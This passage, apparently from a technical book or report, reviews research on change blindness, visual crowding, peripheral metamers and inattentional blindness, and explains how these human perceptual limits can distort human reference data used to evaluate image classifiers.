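One explanation for change blindness is that people store little of a picture beyond its general meaning. Another is that they store more, but the next picture overwrites it. A third is that they keep enough of both pictures to tell them apart but never compare them.

Rensink and colleagues favoured overwriting as the explanation for change blindness. They proposed that attention moves a few objects into a more durable memory and that whatever comes next replaces the rest. A detailed trace of an image normally lasts about 300 milliseconds, far longer than their 80-millisecond blank. If the trace of the first picture had survived the arrival of the second, viewers could have spotted a shifted railing by looking for a double image.

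In *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions* (2000), the same three researchers let viewers study each photograph for 8 seconds before the flicker began and asked them to remember as much as they could. This did not help them find the change. The researchers also varied the blank from 40 to 320 milliseconds, and detection was poor at every duration. Too little study time therefore can't explain the effect, and neither can one particular blank duration.

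Many readers took the 1997 paper to mean that people store almost nothing of a scene. Rensink says this was a misunderstanding, which the paper encouraged by saying too little about short-lived, detailed memory. He also concedes that change blindness reveals little about how much of a static scene people can store. *Evidence for preserved representations in change blindness* (2002) points out that a person may remember the earlier picture but fail to compare it with the later one. Mitroff, Simons and Levin, in *Nothing compares 2 views*, found that people can miss a change and still have access to information about what changed.

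Other evidence suggests that people miss changes at least partly because they fail to store what they saw. *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn* describes further experiments in which one experimenter secretly replaced another during an interaction. Noticing the switch was strongly related to recognising the people involved afterwards. If participants missed the switch only because they failed to compare the two experimenters, they should have recognised them just as well as participants who noticed it.

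Frey and colleagues tested memory directly. As soon as their video ended, a cover hid the picture and a spoken word named the area that had changed colour. The picture then returned, and participants judged whether that area looked the same as just before the cover appeared. After a plain grey cover, they accepted the final colour as unchanged more often than the original one, so they still had a fairly precise memory of the last few moments. After a busy cartoon, which disrupts short-lived visual memory, they accepted the two colours about equally often. They accepted a very different colour, such as purple instead of yellow, much less often, so they were not simply guessing.

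In another experiment, the colour never changed, yet after the cartoon people accepted a similar colour they had never seen about as often as the real one. Frey and colleagues conclude that people have one memory that is precise but brief and another that lasts but is too coarse to distinguish yellow from orange. Even a viewer who compared coarse memories of the two colours might find no difference. The evidence for two memories is not conclusive, since the difference in results between the two covers was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Frey and colleagues propose a further test in which the slow change is much larger, so that even the coarse memory could register it. If people still missed it, failed comparison would be the better explanation.

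Photographs make it hard to vary the size of a change precisely, so Wright, Pellaers and deKergommeaux (2024), in *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, used coloured lines. In their first experiment, 44 students searched a flickering grid of 16 lines for the one that rotated. They took 2.68 seconds on average when it turned by 90 degrees and 2.94 seconds when it turned by 45. The team interprets this as evidence that comparison is easier when the two versions differ more. But a coarse memory would have the same effect, because a vertical line would be easier to tell from a horizontal one than from a diagonal one.

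Later experiments tested memory by changing several features of a line, either together or in turn. Students found a line faster when several features changed in turn than when a single change kept repeating, which suggests that they remembered more than one earlier version. They were faster still when three features changed at once, perhaps because changes made in turn gave memories of the older versions time to fade. In the first experiment, however, students were not reliably faster at finding a line that rotated through four positions, 45 degrees at a time, than one that switched between two. Wright and colleagues conclude that both incomplete memories and failed comparisons can cause change blindness.

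### Changes that register without a report

Scalp electrodes can detect differences in brain activity that a person never reports. In *Event-related potentials reveal rapid registration of features of infrequent changes*, Lyyra, Wikgren and Astikainen (2010) showed participants a stream of photographs in which one in every five was an altered version of the original. Participants searched for the difference and pressed a button when they found it. On average, the altered version had appeared about 14 times by then. In the 13 people whose data the team analysed, the altered pictures shown before detection produced a different brain response from the originals, 60 to 100 milliseconds after they appeared.

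That is very early, and the team doubts that it reflects recognition of a change as such. Cells respond less after responding to the same picture several times in a row, so anything new at that spot could produce a stronger signal. But even this explanation requires the visual system to respond differently to the two pictures.

File, Petro and colleagues (2022) reused the 1997 photographs in *Automatic change detection*. Their 22 volunteers watched a small cross and pressed a button whenever its two lines swapped lengths, while photographs flickered behind it with the original timing. After five to eight repetitions of one version, the next picture was either the same or altered. Overall, altered pictures produced a more negative signal at the back of the head between 280 and 330 milliseconds after they appeared. The effect was large when a marginal object changed colour, but did not appear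 in the averages when a marginal object moved or disappeared. The volunteers had no reason to attend to the photographs, and the team inferred that the changes went unnoticed without asking them whether they had noticed anything.

Earlier results were mixed. File and colleagues list several experiments in which unreported changes produced the same signal as no change. Many of these used a single pair of pictures, so repetition may be necessary for a difference in the signal to appear. The brain evidence therefore shows that the visual system can distinguish two pictures even when nobody reports a difference, but it doesn't establish that people register every change they miss.

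People can also know that something has changed without knowing what. In an earlier experiment by Rensink, viewers of a flickering picture pressed a key when they first suspected a change and again when they could see it. About 30 percent regularly left more than a second between the two presses. Critics replied that these people might have made the first press on weaker evidence and then waited for the change to repeat before pressing again. When the critics raised the cut-off from 1 second to 1.5, more than 80 percent of the people who had seemed to sense changes no longer met it. Viewers who seemed to sense changes also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they needed less evidence to report a change.

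Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, avoided this problem by showing each pair only once. Ten people saw two portraits of the same woman for 1.5 seconds each, with a 1-second blank between them. They had to judge whether any of nine things, such as her glasses or hat, had changed and, if so, which. On average, they reported a change in 73 of the 100 changed pairs, naming the right item in 60 and the wrong one in 13.

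Some of those 13 must have been guesses, and 40 pairs without a change made it possible to estimate how many. If someone says "yes" to a share P of the unchanged pairs and to Y of the 100 changed ones, and can always name a change that they really detect, the expected number of wrong choices is

N = (8/9) × P/(1 − P) × (100 − Y).

For example, suppose a person misses 36 of 100 changes but says "yes" to a quarter of those anyway. The person then says "yes" 73 times, from 64 real detections and 9 guesses. With nine items to choose from, 8 of the 9 guesses will be wrong. Using each participant's own false-alarm rate, Howe and Webb expected 8.7 wrong choices on average. The remaining 4.3 are a small but statistically reliable sign that people sometimes detect a change they can't identify. *Sensing and seeing associated with overlapping occipitoparietal activation in simultaneous EEG-fMRI* supports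 the distinction with brain scans, which showed more activity in visual and parietal areas when people sensed a colour change without being able to locate it than when they missed it completely.

The gap between detecting and identifying a change becomes much wider when nothing comes between the two pictures. Hughes, Caplovitz and colleagues (2012), in *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification*, showed nine observers a ring of 18 coloured shapes for half a second, then immediately replaced it with a ring in which one item differed. The observers detected 93.1 percent of the changes, with almost no false alarms, and nearly always pointed to the right place. But they correctly named the colour and shape of the original item in only 18.5 percent of those cases, compared with about 7 percent by guessing. They had evidently detected most of the changes from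 the sudden signal, without comparing what the two items were.

### Why an unnoticed difference is an unsafe test

Let h(x) be the label a person gives to an image x seen alone, and let s(x, x′) be the person's answer, "same" or "different", when shown both x and x′. The person's decision is invariant if h(x) = h(x′). Change-blindness experiments measure s instead, and s can be "same" even when h(x) and h(x′) differ, as with the two road photographs.

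This is possible under each explanation of change blindness. If the second photograph overwrote the first, or if the viewer remembered both but never compared them, the viewer could still have named the pedestrian while the first was on the screen. If the viewer took in little of the first photograph, the pedestrian may have gone unnoticed even then. But that viewer was looking for any change anywhere, and a labelling task is more specific. Asking "Is there a pedestrian?" works much like the verbal cue in the flicker experiment, because the viewer then knows what to look for.

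A classifier does not compare an image with an earlier one, so there is no reason for it to share a limit on human comparison. A program that does compare images need not share the limit either. If two image files are identical except that a pedestrian is missing from one, the program can subtract one from the other and find every altered pixel. Real photographs of the same street are harder to compare because camera movement and changing light alter nearly every pixel, but this difficulty is unrelated to the blank screen that keeps people from noticing changes.

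Same-or-different questions still appeal to engineers because they work for any kind of image and don't require a list of labels, so a single set of answers seems to serve every classifier. Removing the blank screen between the two images makes the answers more reliable, but people can still miss a change. When Simons and colleagues swapped pictures instantly, all nine viewers missed the same colour change, one of 64 in the study. The colour difference was fairly large, but the contrast had barely changed.

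Labelling each image separately avoids change blindness, so it does not affect the human-tolerated ranges that Hu and colleagues measured this way. Those ranges may still contain other human errors, such as objects missed at a glance.

Some of the data behind perceptual-similarity formulas come from same-or-different questions with a gap between the images. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares images by the activity they produce inside a neural network. As one check on such formulas, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph for one second, nothing for 250 milliseconds, and then a distorted version for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. The gap is as long as the blank that Simons and colleagues used, so some of the "same" answers may reflect a failure to compare the patches rather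 than a difference too small to see.

The effect on LPIPS is probably small. Zhang and colleagues trained it on people's choices of which of two distorted patches was closer to the original, and used the same-or-different answers only for testing. The patches were also only 64 by 64 pixels, and distortions such as blur and noise affected the whole patch. The pedestrian from the road photographs would fill about 9 percent of such a patch, so there would be few other places to look. The risk is much greater if an engineer uses the same procedure with whole street scenes to decide which changes a classifier must ignore. Each trial would then be a single cycle of the flicker experiment, in which people often needed ten or more cycles.

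## Crowding and the loss of detail in peripheral vision

Labelling images one at a time avoids change blindness, but people can still mislabel an object they don't see well enough. After one glance at a busy street, a person may know that several upright things are at the kerb but be unable to say whether any is a pedestrian, and crowding is usually the main reason.

### Seen but not identified

Researchers often demonstrate crowding with letters. The viewer looks at a cross while three letters appear some way to one side, and has to name the middle one. If the letters are close together, the viewer can see that they are letters, and that they are black and fairly sharp, but can't identify the middle one. Without the outer two, the viewer can read the middle letter, although its size and distance from the point of gaze have not changed.

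Enlarging letters helps when the problem is sharpness, but it helps with crowding only if the centres of the letters also move further apart. Crowding also worsens faster than sharpness with distance from the point of gaze. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements in which the size of the smallest legible letter doubles by 2.72 degrees from the point of gaze, whereas the spacing that letters need doubles by 0.45 degrees. Both grow roughly in a straight line. At 10 degrees, a letter on its own therefore has to be about 4.7 times as large as at the point of gaze, while letters in a group have to be about 23 times as far apart.

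Other estimates of the loss of sharpness differ somewhat, but none comes close to 23. The rule of thumb 2/(2 + E) implies a sixfold loss at 10 degrees, while *Resolution limit of the eye* reports a 2.3-fold loss for light and dark detail and nearly fivefold for colour. A person's sharpness of vision also doesn't predict how badly crowding affects them. Among the 50 people whom Kurzawski and colleagues tested, the correlation between sharpness at the point of gaze and crowding in the periphery was 0.04, so an ordinary eye test would not identify the people with the worst crowding.

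Crowding also differs from masking, in which one pattern makes another hard to detect. The patch of noise that followed each picture in the experiments of Hu and colleagues was a mask. In crowding, the viewer still detects the object and can often report something about the group it belongs to. For example, people who cannot report the tilt of one striped patch among several can still report the average tilt. The visual system seems to have combined the information rather than lost it. People's answers may therefore be a sound reference for whether something is at the kerb but not for whether it is a pedestrian, even when the same people judge the same photographs.

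### Bouma's rule

In 1970, the vision researcher Herman Bouma found that a letter is free of interference only if no other letter lies within about half its eccentricity, which is its angular distance from the point of gaze. A letter at 4 degrees needs about 2 degrees of clear space, and one at 10 degrees about 5. This distance is the *critical spacing*. Bouma later lowered the fraction from 0.5 to 0.4. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* calls the rule remarkably robust because it holds over at least a hundredfold range and for digits, gratings and many other patterns as well as letters, but also calls "about half the eccentricity" a deceptively simple summary.

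One problem is that a pure proportion would make the critical spacing zero at the point of gaze, where it is in fact about 0.08 degrees. Researchers therefore add a constant:

s = b(φ + φ₀),

where s is the critical spacing, φ the eccentricity, b the slope and φ₀ a small constant, all but b in degrees.

Kurzawski and colleagues tested how well this equation describes different people. They used an eye tracker to make sure that each observer was looking at the cross, then showed three letters for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the observer to look at them directly. The letters could appear to the left or right of the cross, above it or below it, so the observer could not prepare for one place. Over 35 trials, a program adjusted the spacing between the letters to find the spacing at which the observer named the middle letter correctly 70 percent of the time.

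With a single slope of 0.23 for everyone, the equation explained 82 percent of the variation in the 650 measurements. Including the direction from the point of gaze, the arrangement of the letters, the font and the individual raised this to 94 percent. Direction made the largest difference. The slopes below are corrected for differences from Bouma's method, such as the number of letters to choose from.

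| Position of the letters | Corrected slope | Critical spacing at 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right of the point of gaze | 0.24 | 2.4 degrees |
| Left | 0.31 | 3.1 degrees |
| Below | 0.39 | 3.9 degrees |
| Above | 0.50 | 5.0 degrees |

Half the eccentricity is therefore right for objects above the point of gaze but too large for objects in other directions. The figures differ partly because Bouma's half was the distance for complete isolation, whereas the slopes in the table mark the distance at which people are right 75 percent of the time. By that looser standard, Bouma's data give a slope of 0.35. Half the eccentricity is the better figure for an engineer who wants to be sure that neighbours had no effect on people's answers.

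The table also applies only to neighbours on the line through the point of gaze and the target, such as an object just to the left or right of a target that is off to the right. Neighbours at right angles to that line interfere only within about half the distance. A neighbour further from the point of gaze than the target interferes more than one on the near side. Crowding also gets worse when the neighbours resemble the target or there are more of them.

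A straight line underestimates critical spacing at large eccentricities. Ten of the observers also did the test at 20 and 30 degrees. The best straight line through their results gives a critical spacing of 9.1 degrees at 30 degrees eccentricity, but a curve that fits the data better gives 12.7 degrees.

All these figures depend on controlling where people look. Kurzawski and colleagues also tested 100 people without an eye tracker and found an average slope of 0.12 for letters to the left and right, compared with 0.20 when they monitored gaze. They concluded that some people had looked towards a place where they expected the letters instead of at the cross.

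### A photograph shown for a fifth of a second

In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, which is too short to look at a second part of it. Vision researchers often choose this duration for that reason. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, used it to minimise eye movements.

Suppose a viewer is looking at the middle of a street photograph on a screen 57 centimetres away, where one centimetre covers about one degree of visual angle. A pedestrian 10 centimetres to the left is large enough to recognise if nothing else is nearby. By Bouma's rule, anything whose centre lies within about 5 centimetres of the pedestrian, such as a litter bin, a signpost or a second pedestrian, can make the pedestrian hard to identify.

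By the more recent averages, a bin 3 centimetres to one side of the pedestrian is just inside the critical spacing of 3.1 degrees. If the photograph were flipped so that both were on the right, the bin would be outside the critical spacing there, which is 2.4 degrees, and more viewers would recognise the pedestrian. A sign 3 centimetres directly above the pedestrian's centre would probably interfere little with recognition, whether the pedestrian was on the left or the right. These spacings were measured with letters, so they are only approximate for street furniture.

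The equation also gives an estimate of how much a person can identify without moving the eyes. *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance* calculates how many letters would fit into the visual field if each had just enough room. At any point, one letter needs an area equal to the critical spacing along the line to the point of gaze multiplied by the critical spacing across it. If the first is a times the second, adding up the letters out to a radius R gives

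N = (2πa/b²) × [ln(1 + R/φ₀) − R/(R + φ₀)].

With a = 2, b = 0.27 and φ₀ = 0.24 degrees, a circular picture with a radius of 15 degrees has room for about 550 letters. Half of them lie within 2.7 degrees of the point of gaze, in about 3 percent of the picture's area.

Crowding could distort a human-tolerated range. Suppose people are tested on 100 street photographs, each with a pedestrian. In 60 of them the pedestrian stands clear of other objects, and people answer correctly 95 percent of the time. In the other 40 the pedestrian is crowded, and people guess, answering correctly half the time. Their overall accuracy is 77 percent. If frost then completely hides the 40 crowded pedestrians but leaves the other 60 easy to recognise, people still guess about the 40, and their overall accuracy stays at 77 percent. Because the experiment detects no drop, the human-tolerated range expands to include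 frost that has hidden 40 pedestrians.

The procedure would not reveal the mistake, because each altered photograph keeps the original's label. Someone who guesses "pedestrian" when frost has hidden the pedestrian counts as correct.

Crowding could also make the range too narrow. If a little blur made the pedestrian look more like the bin, people's accuracy might fall at a lower level of blur than it would if they looked straight at the pedestrian. The requirement for the classifier would then be weaker than careful human vision could justify.

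These effects are probably small in the ranges that Hu and colleagues measured with ImageNet photographs, whose subjects are often large. They would matter more in an experiment with street scenes. They would also be hard to correct for afterwards. To calculate eccentricity, an experimenter needs to know where people were looking and how far they were from the screen, and this information is usually missing when people are recruited through an online marketplace.

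### Summary statistics in the periphery

The leading explanation of crowding is that peripheral vision keeps a statistical summary of each region instead of a detailed picture. Cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process images, respond to edges of a particular orientation and size at a particular place. On this account, later stages combine those responses and average them over a wider region. The averages might show that a region contains many vertical edges and that they tend to meet horizontal ones, but not exactly where. If a pedestrian and a bin fall into the same region, their edges contribute to the same averages, and the viewer cannot tell which edges belong to which object.

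The regions grow with eccentricity, which would explain why the critical spacing also grows. The account also explains why people can report an average tilt but not the individual tilts. Storing averages takes less capacity than storing every edge, and a person who needs the detail can usually look straight at it.

Freeman and Simoncelli tested this idea in 2011 with *metamers*, physically different images that an observer cannot tell apart under stated viewing conditions. They wrote a computer model of the averaging process and used it to summarise a photograph. A program then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until their summary matched the photograph's. The resulting picture matched the photograph near the point where the viewer was meant to look, but objects further out were scrambled beyond recognition. If the model discards the same information as human vision, two such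 pictures should look identical to somebody who keeps looking at that point.

The crucial setting is the *scaling*, the diameter of a region divided by its distance from the point of gaze. A larger scaling averages over wider regions and scrambles more of the picture. Four observers saw two synthetic pictures, each for 200 milliseconds, and then said which one a third picture matched. They did no better than chance until the scaling exceeded about 0.48. This limit, the *critical scaling*, was close to Bouma's value of one half. It also matched the scaling of the regions to which individual cells respond in V2, the next area of the cortex after V1. Doubling the viewing time or telling observers where to attend improved their scores at scalings above the limit but did not change the limit itself.

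A further test linked the model to crowding. Observers looked directly at synthetic versions of letter triplets and recognised the middle letter about as often as they did in other trials, where they saw real triplets from the corner of the eye.

### Comparing the copy with the original

The observers in that experiment compared synthetic pictures only with each other, never with the original photographs. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) explain in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* that this matters because two samples of random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as a photograph are hard to tell apart, but anyone can tell either from the photograph.

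They therefore repeated the test with originals included. Eight observers saw three pictures in a row, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out while an eye tracker checked their gaze. Ten of the 20 photographs showed mostly textures, such as grass or gravel, and ten were scenes with mostly distinct objects, buildings, faces or text. At a scaling of about 0.5, every observer could tell the originals from the synthetic pictures well above chance. The critical scaling was about 0.36 for the textures and 0.22 for the scenes. Observers could tell some scenes from their copies even at 0.25, the smallest scaling the program could handle, at which each picture took about 35 hours to generate.

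The difference between textures and scenes is a problem for the model. If peripheral vision turned everything into texture, a scrambled building should be no easier to notice than scrambled gravel. In a second experiment, Wallis and colleagues scrambled a single round patch of a photograph, 6 degrees from the point of gaze. Four observers had trouble finding even a patch with a radius of nearly 5 degrees on a texture, but easily detected patches of 3.4 degrees or more on scene-like parts of the photograph.

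Broderick and colleagues returned to the problem with simpler models and much larger pictures, 53.6 by 42.2 degrees. One model averaged only brightness. The other also averaged the strength of the pattern at several orientations and sizes, which they call spectral energy. Eight observers saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, a blank for half a second, and then the picture again with either its left or its right half replaced, and had to say which half had changed. The critical scaling depended heavily on both the model and the comparison:

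| What the model averages | Two synthetic pictures | Original and synthetic picture |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (Broderick and colleagues) | No limit found | 0.016 |
| Spectral energy (Broderick and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Texture statistics (Freeman and Simoncelli) | 0.48 | Not tested |
| Texture statistics, textures (Wallis and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Texture statistics, scenes (Wallis and colleagues) | 0.28 | 0.22 |

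At 10 degrees from the point of gaze, a scaling of 0.016 gives a region 0.16 degrees wide. People evidently detect much finer differences in peripheral brightness than one would expect from the single figure of "half the eccentricity".

Critical scaling also depends on the image from which synthesis starts. One observer, who was also one of the researchers, compared pictures built from other photographs instead of from noise. Traces of those photographs survived in the periphery, and the critical scaling for two synthetic pictures under the spectral energy model fell from about 0.25 to 0.11. The program can produce only a small sample of all the pictures with a given summary, and the sample built from noise happened to include pictures that people find especially hard to tell apart.

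An engineer can make the same mistake by assuming that if people cannot tell two frosted versions of a photograph apart, either version must look like the original, or that the right answer must still be the same. The engineer needs to compare each frosted version with the original.

Broderick and colleagues, unlike Wallis and colleagues, found much the same critical scaling for every photograph, but how well people did above that scaling varied between photographs. With the spectral energy model, observers rarely noticed changes to a picture of a llama, however wide the averaging regions, but easily noticed changes to a picture of New York, which has many straight edges. The studies used different models, so both results may be right. Either way, a measurement made with grass and gravel is a poor basis for a requirement that will apply to streets.

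A classifier can safely treat true metamers, which are different images that a viewer cannot tell apart, as equivalent only if its task needs no more detail than the viewer had. Chance-level discrimination is the strictest of the four measures of human invariance, but a pair of images can meet it even when a pedestrian in the periphery of one is an unrecognisable smear in the other. Observers would see the difference at once if they looked straight at it.

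### Why a fixed region is not enough

Other evidence against simple averaging comes from grouping, the tendency to see some parts of an image as belonging together. Adding clutter inside the region where crowding occurs can make crowding weaker, and objects outside that region can also affect it. Neither would happen if crowding resulted only from averaging over a fixed region. In experiments by Manassi, Sayim and Herzog, people judged a small offset between two lines. Drawing a square around the lines made the task harder, but adding a row of more squares made it easier again, even though these lay well beyond the distance at which Bouma's rule would predict any effect. A likely explanation is that people saw the surrounding square as part of the row, so the lines stood out as a separate object.

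Small changes close to the target can also reduce crowding more than Bouma's rule suggests. Wallis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program searched for arrangements of short lines that made a target line 6 degrees from the point of gaze easiest to judge. Turning only the two nearest lines, 0.75 degrees from the target, perpendicular to it removed much of the crowding. Bouma's rule predicts interference from lines up to about 3 degrees away, so the program should have needed to change a much larger area.

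Wallis and colleagues suspect that junctions, where one edge meets another, help the visual system separate objects. Among their 20 photographs, those with more junctions tended to have a lower critical scaling, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

Wallis and colleagues accept a weaker form of the summary account, in which summary statistics predict how well people perform many peripheral tasks, including identifying crowded objects. They dispute the claim that these statistics also capture how the periphery looks. For a human reference based on labels, performance matters more than appearance. But grouping can strengthen or weaken crowding, so an engineer cannot work out which answers to discard just by counting the neighbours within a circle around each object. For example, a pedestrian beside a long, regular fence may be easier to identify than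 one beside two bins.

### Colour that nobody missed

Crowding affects fine detail, but people can also fail to notice the loss of something as basic as colour. In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) had 160 people look around virtual-reality scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal or a street dance, while an eye tracker in the headset followed their gaze. The participants had no other task. In the fifth scene, after 7 seconds in full colour, everything beyond a certain distance from the point of gaze faded to grey over 5 seconds and stayed grey for another 8. The coloured area moved with the eyes, so whatever a person looked at directly was always in colour.

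| Radius of the coloured area | People who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30% |
| 17.5 degrees | 50% |
| 25 degrees | 65% |
| 32.5 degrees | 83% |

A coloured area with a radius of 10 degrees covers less than 5 percent of the visual field. When the researchers put people back into the scene and told them about the effect, all of them could see the grey. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of colour and pressed a button when they saw it. They detected it about half the time when the coloured area had a radius of 37.5 degrees.

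Cohen and colleagues conclude that the retina is not the main limit, because people can see colour well in the periphery if the coloured area is large enough. They attribute the misses mostly to attention, with some contribution from crowding. The gradual fade probably also helped to hide the change, as in slow change blindness. According to *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, it is still an open question whether the brain fills in the missing colour. Memory may also play a part, as *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026) links awareness of peripheral colour to memory of the scene.

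This experiment does not show that a driving system may ignore colour away from the centre of its image. The participants were reporting whether they had noticed anything odd. If asked whether a traffic light on the left was red or green, they would have looked at it, and the headset would have shown it in colour.

### Machines in clutter

A camera image has no point of gaze, and an ordinary classifier analyses the corners of the picture the same way as the middle. Clutter can still cause errors, though for different reasons than in human peripheral vision.

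Much of the early work used convolutional networks, classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole image and combine the results over larger and larger areas. In 2017, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio trained such networks on isolated objects and tested them with other objects nearby. Accuracy fell as the neighbours became closer and more numerous, which resembles human crowding. The drop was larger in networks that averaged over wide areas at an early stage. The comparison put the networks at a slight disadvantage, since people grow up seeing objects in clutter, but training the networks on cluttered images did not make them robust to kinds of clutter absent from the training images.

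In 2019, Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi tested three networks with the kinds of letter tests psychologists use and found that their resemblance to human crowding was superficial. In people, crowding hardly depends on the size of the letters, gets worse when neighbours look like the target, and often leads to reports of a neighbouring letter instead of the target. These effects were weak, absent or reversed in the networks.

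Later researchers tried giving machines human peripheral vision. For the COCO-Periph dataset, published in 2024, Harrington and colleagues used a summary-statistics model to transform ordinary photographs so that they contained roughly the information available to a person at a given eccentricity. Object detectors did worse on these images than people did when viewing the originals peripherally. Training on the transformed images narrowed the gap, but the detectors' sensitivity to clutter still differed from that of people. People can apparently make better use of degraded information, so a machine given human peripheral vision might lose the same detail without having the skill that partly makes up for it.

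Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have also had trouble with clutter. *VisualOverload* (Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 of them on 2,720 questions about crowded scenes. The questions required no specialist knowledge. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 69.5 percent correctly overall and 19.6 percent on the hardest set. Current models are much stronger and may do far better on this test. But *Robust Grounding with MLLMs Against Occlusion and Small Objects* (2026) reports that recent models still had trouble locating a described object in a crowded scene, and *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes similar failures in models that control robots.

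*Robust Grounding* traces the difficulty to objects that are small or partly hidden behind others. Those are problems with the image, and a person looking straight at the object would face them too. But in human crowding, the object can be large and in full view. When a pedestrian is in a viewer's peripheral vision, moving a bin from 3 degrees to 6 degrees away from the pedestrian can make the pedestrian recognisable, even though no more of the pedestrian is visible than before. A classifier doesn't have this reason to fail when the bin is close, so copying people's answers would give it an error it might not otherwise make.

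Machines also ignore differences that are obvious to people. *MAME*, a study of methods for finding metamers, uses the term for physically different inputs that a system, human or artificial, treats as equivalent. To make a *model metamer*, researchers record the activity that a photograph produces at one stage of a neural network, then adjust the pixels of a noise image until it produces the same activity. The method is like Freeman and Simoncelli's, but with the network in place of the model of human vision.

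In 2023, Feather and colleagues showed people metamers from a range of networks and asked them to name what they saw. People could usually recognise the object in metamers matched to the original photograph at an early stage of the network. Many of those matched at a late stage, close to the network's final answer, were unrecognisable, although the network responded to them almost exactly as it did to the photographs. Changes to the networks' training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did. Metamers from one network were often unrecognisable to other networks as well, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

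Comparing a network with human vision can reveal when the network ignores something it should not, as when it labels an image as an elephant but people see noise. Crowding creates the opposite problem, because people then ignore something the network could have used. Measuring only how often people and the network agree does not show which of them is at fault.

### When the label itself misses the change

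Unlike change blindness, crowding can affect how a person labels an image seen alone. Suppose one photograph shows a pedestrian between a signpost and a bin, 10 degrees from where the viewer is looking. In a second photograph, a post box of about the same size replaces the pedestrian. Each viewer sees only one photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and must answer "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". If crowding prevents viewers from telling a pedestrian from a post box, about half might answer "pedestrian" for either photograph.

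The usual measure of agreement would then find nothing wrong. If a share p of viewers answers "pedestrian" for one photograph and a share q for the other, the chance that two different people give matching answers is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p and q both at 0.5, two people who saw different photographs would agree 50 percent of the time. Two people who both saw the first photograph would agree just as often, so replacing the pedestrian seems to have made no difference. If the viewers looked straight at the spot instead, 98 percent might answer "pedestrian" for the first photograph and 2 percent for the second. Two people who saw the first would then agree 96 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two who saw different photographs.

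The two cases differ only in the direction of gaze. At the point of gaze, letters need a spacing of only about 0.08 degrees, less than a millimetre on a screen 57 centimetres away, so a bin 3 centimetres from the pedestrian no longer crowds the pedestrian. A viewer who has time to look along the kerb can bring each object to the point of gaze in turn, which removes most of the crowding. Looking along the kerb does not help with a pedestrian hidden behind the bin, or one the viewer never thinks to look for.

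## Unattended objects and the difference between seeing and reporting

Looking straight at an object removes most crowding, but people can still fail to report the object. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count the passes between players in white shirts. A woman in a gorilla suit walked through the scene and stayed in view for 5 seconds, but about half the viewers did not report her. In Smithsonian Magazine's *But did you see the gorilla*, Simons recalls that she faced the camera and thumped her chest, and that some people looked right at her without seeing her. In 2010 he made a sequel for viewers who were expecting the gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events.

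*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for calling such a miss inattentional blindness. The object must be completely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without noticing it, and the researchers must find out directly, usually by asking, whether people noticed it.

What people notice depends on their task as well as on the image, so an engineer cannot predict from the image alone which objects people will miss. When people track black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones, they notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. The reverse is true when they track the white shapes. About 30 percent of people miss even a red cross among the black and white shapes.

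### A gorilla in a lung scan

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and contained about ten nodules. In the last scan, a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and neither did any of 25 people without medical training. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and an eye tracker showed that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked directly at it. The gorilla was dark, whereas the nodules were bright.

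Radiologists searching for one thing can miss signs of real illness as well as a medically meaningless gorilla. In a later experiment, 50 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes, and 33 radiologists missed the mass while 15 missed the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues point out that noticing one of the two could have prompted a radiologist to look for more or to stop looking, so neither figure is a clean measure of inattentional blindness.

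The instructions given to observers can affect what they report more than the images do. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, radiologists examined MRI scans of 60 patients who were known to have lesions. In routine readings, they missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. An engineer who used the routine readings as the human reference would conclude that radiologists detect these lesions in 65 percent of patients, while the targeted readings would give a figure of about 92 percent.

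A second task can have a similar effect. Surgeons watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Three of the 39 who also counted the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. About 90 percent of both groups noticed the suture.

Choosing better observers does not reliably prevent them from missing unexpected objects. Experienced police officers missed a gun on a dashboard less often than trainees (33 percent against 58 percent). But experience made little difference among 699 anaesthetists and trainees who saw a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in it, and only 34 of them reported the head. Robson and Tangen (2023) found in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* that expertise can even increase inattentional blindness. Hults and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of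 74 groups of people, in which standard tests of mental ability barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object.

### Drivers who looked but failed to see

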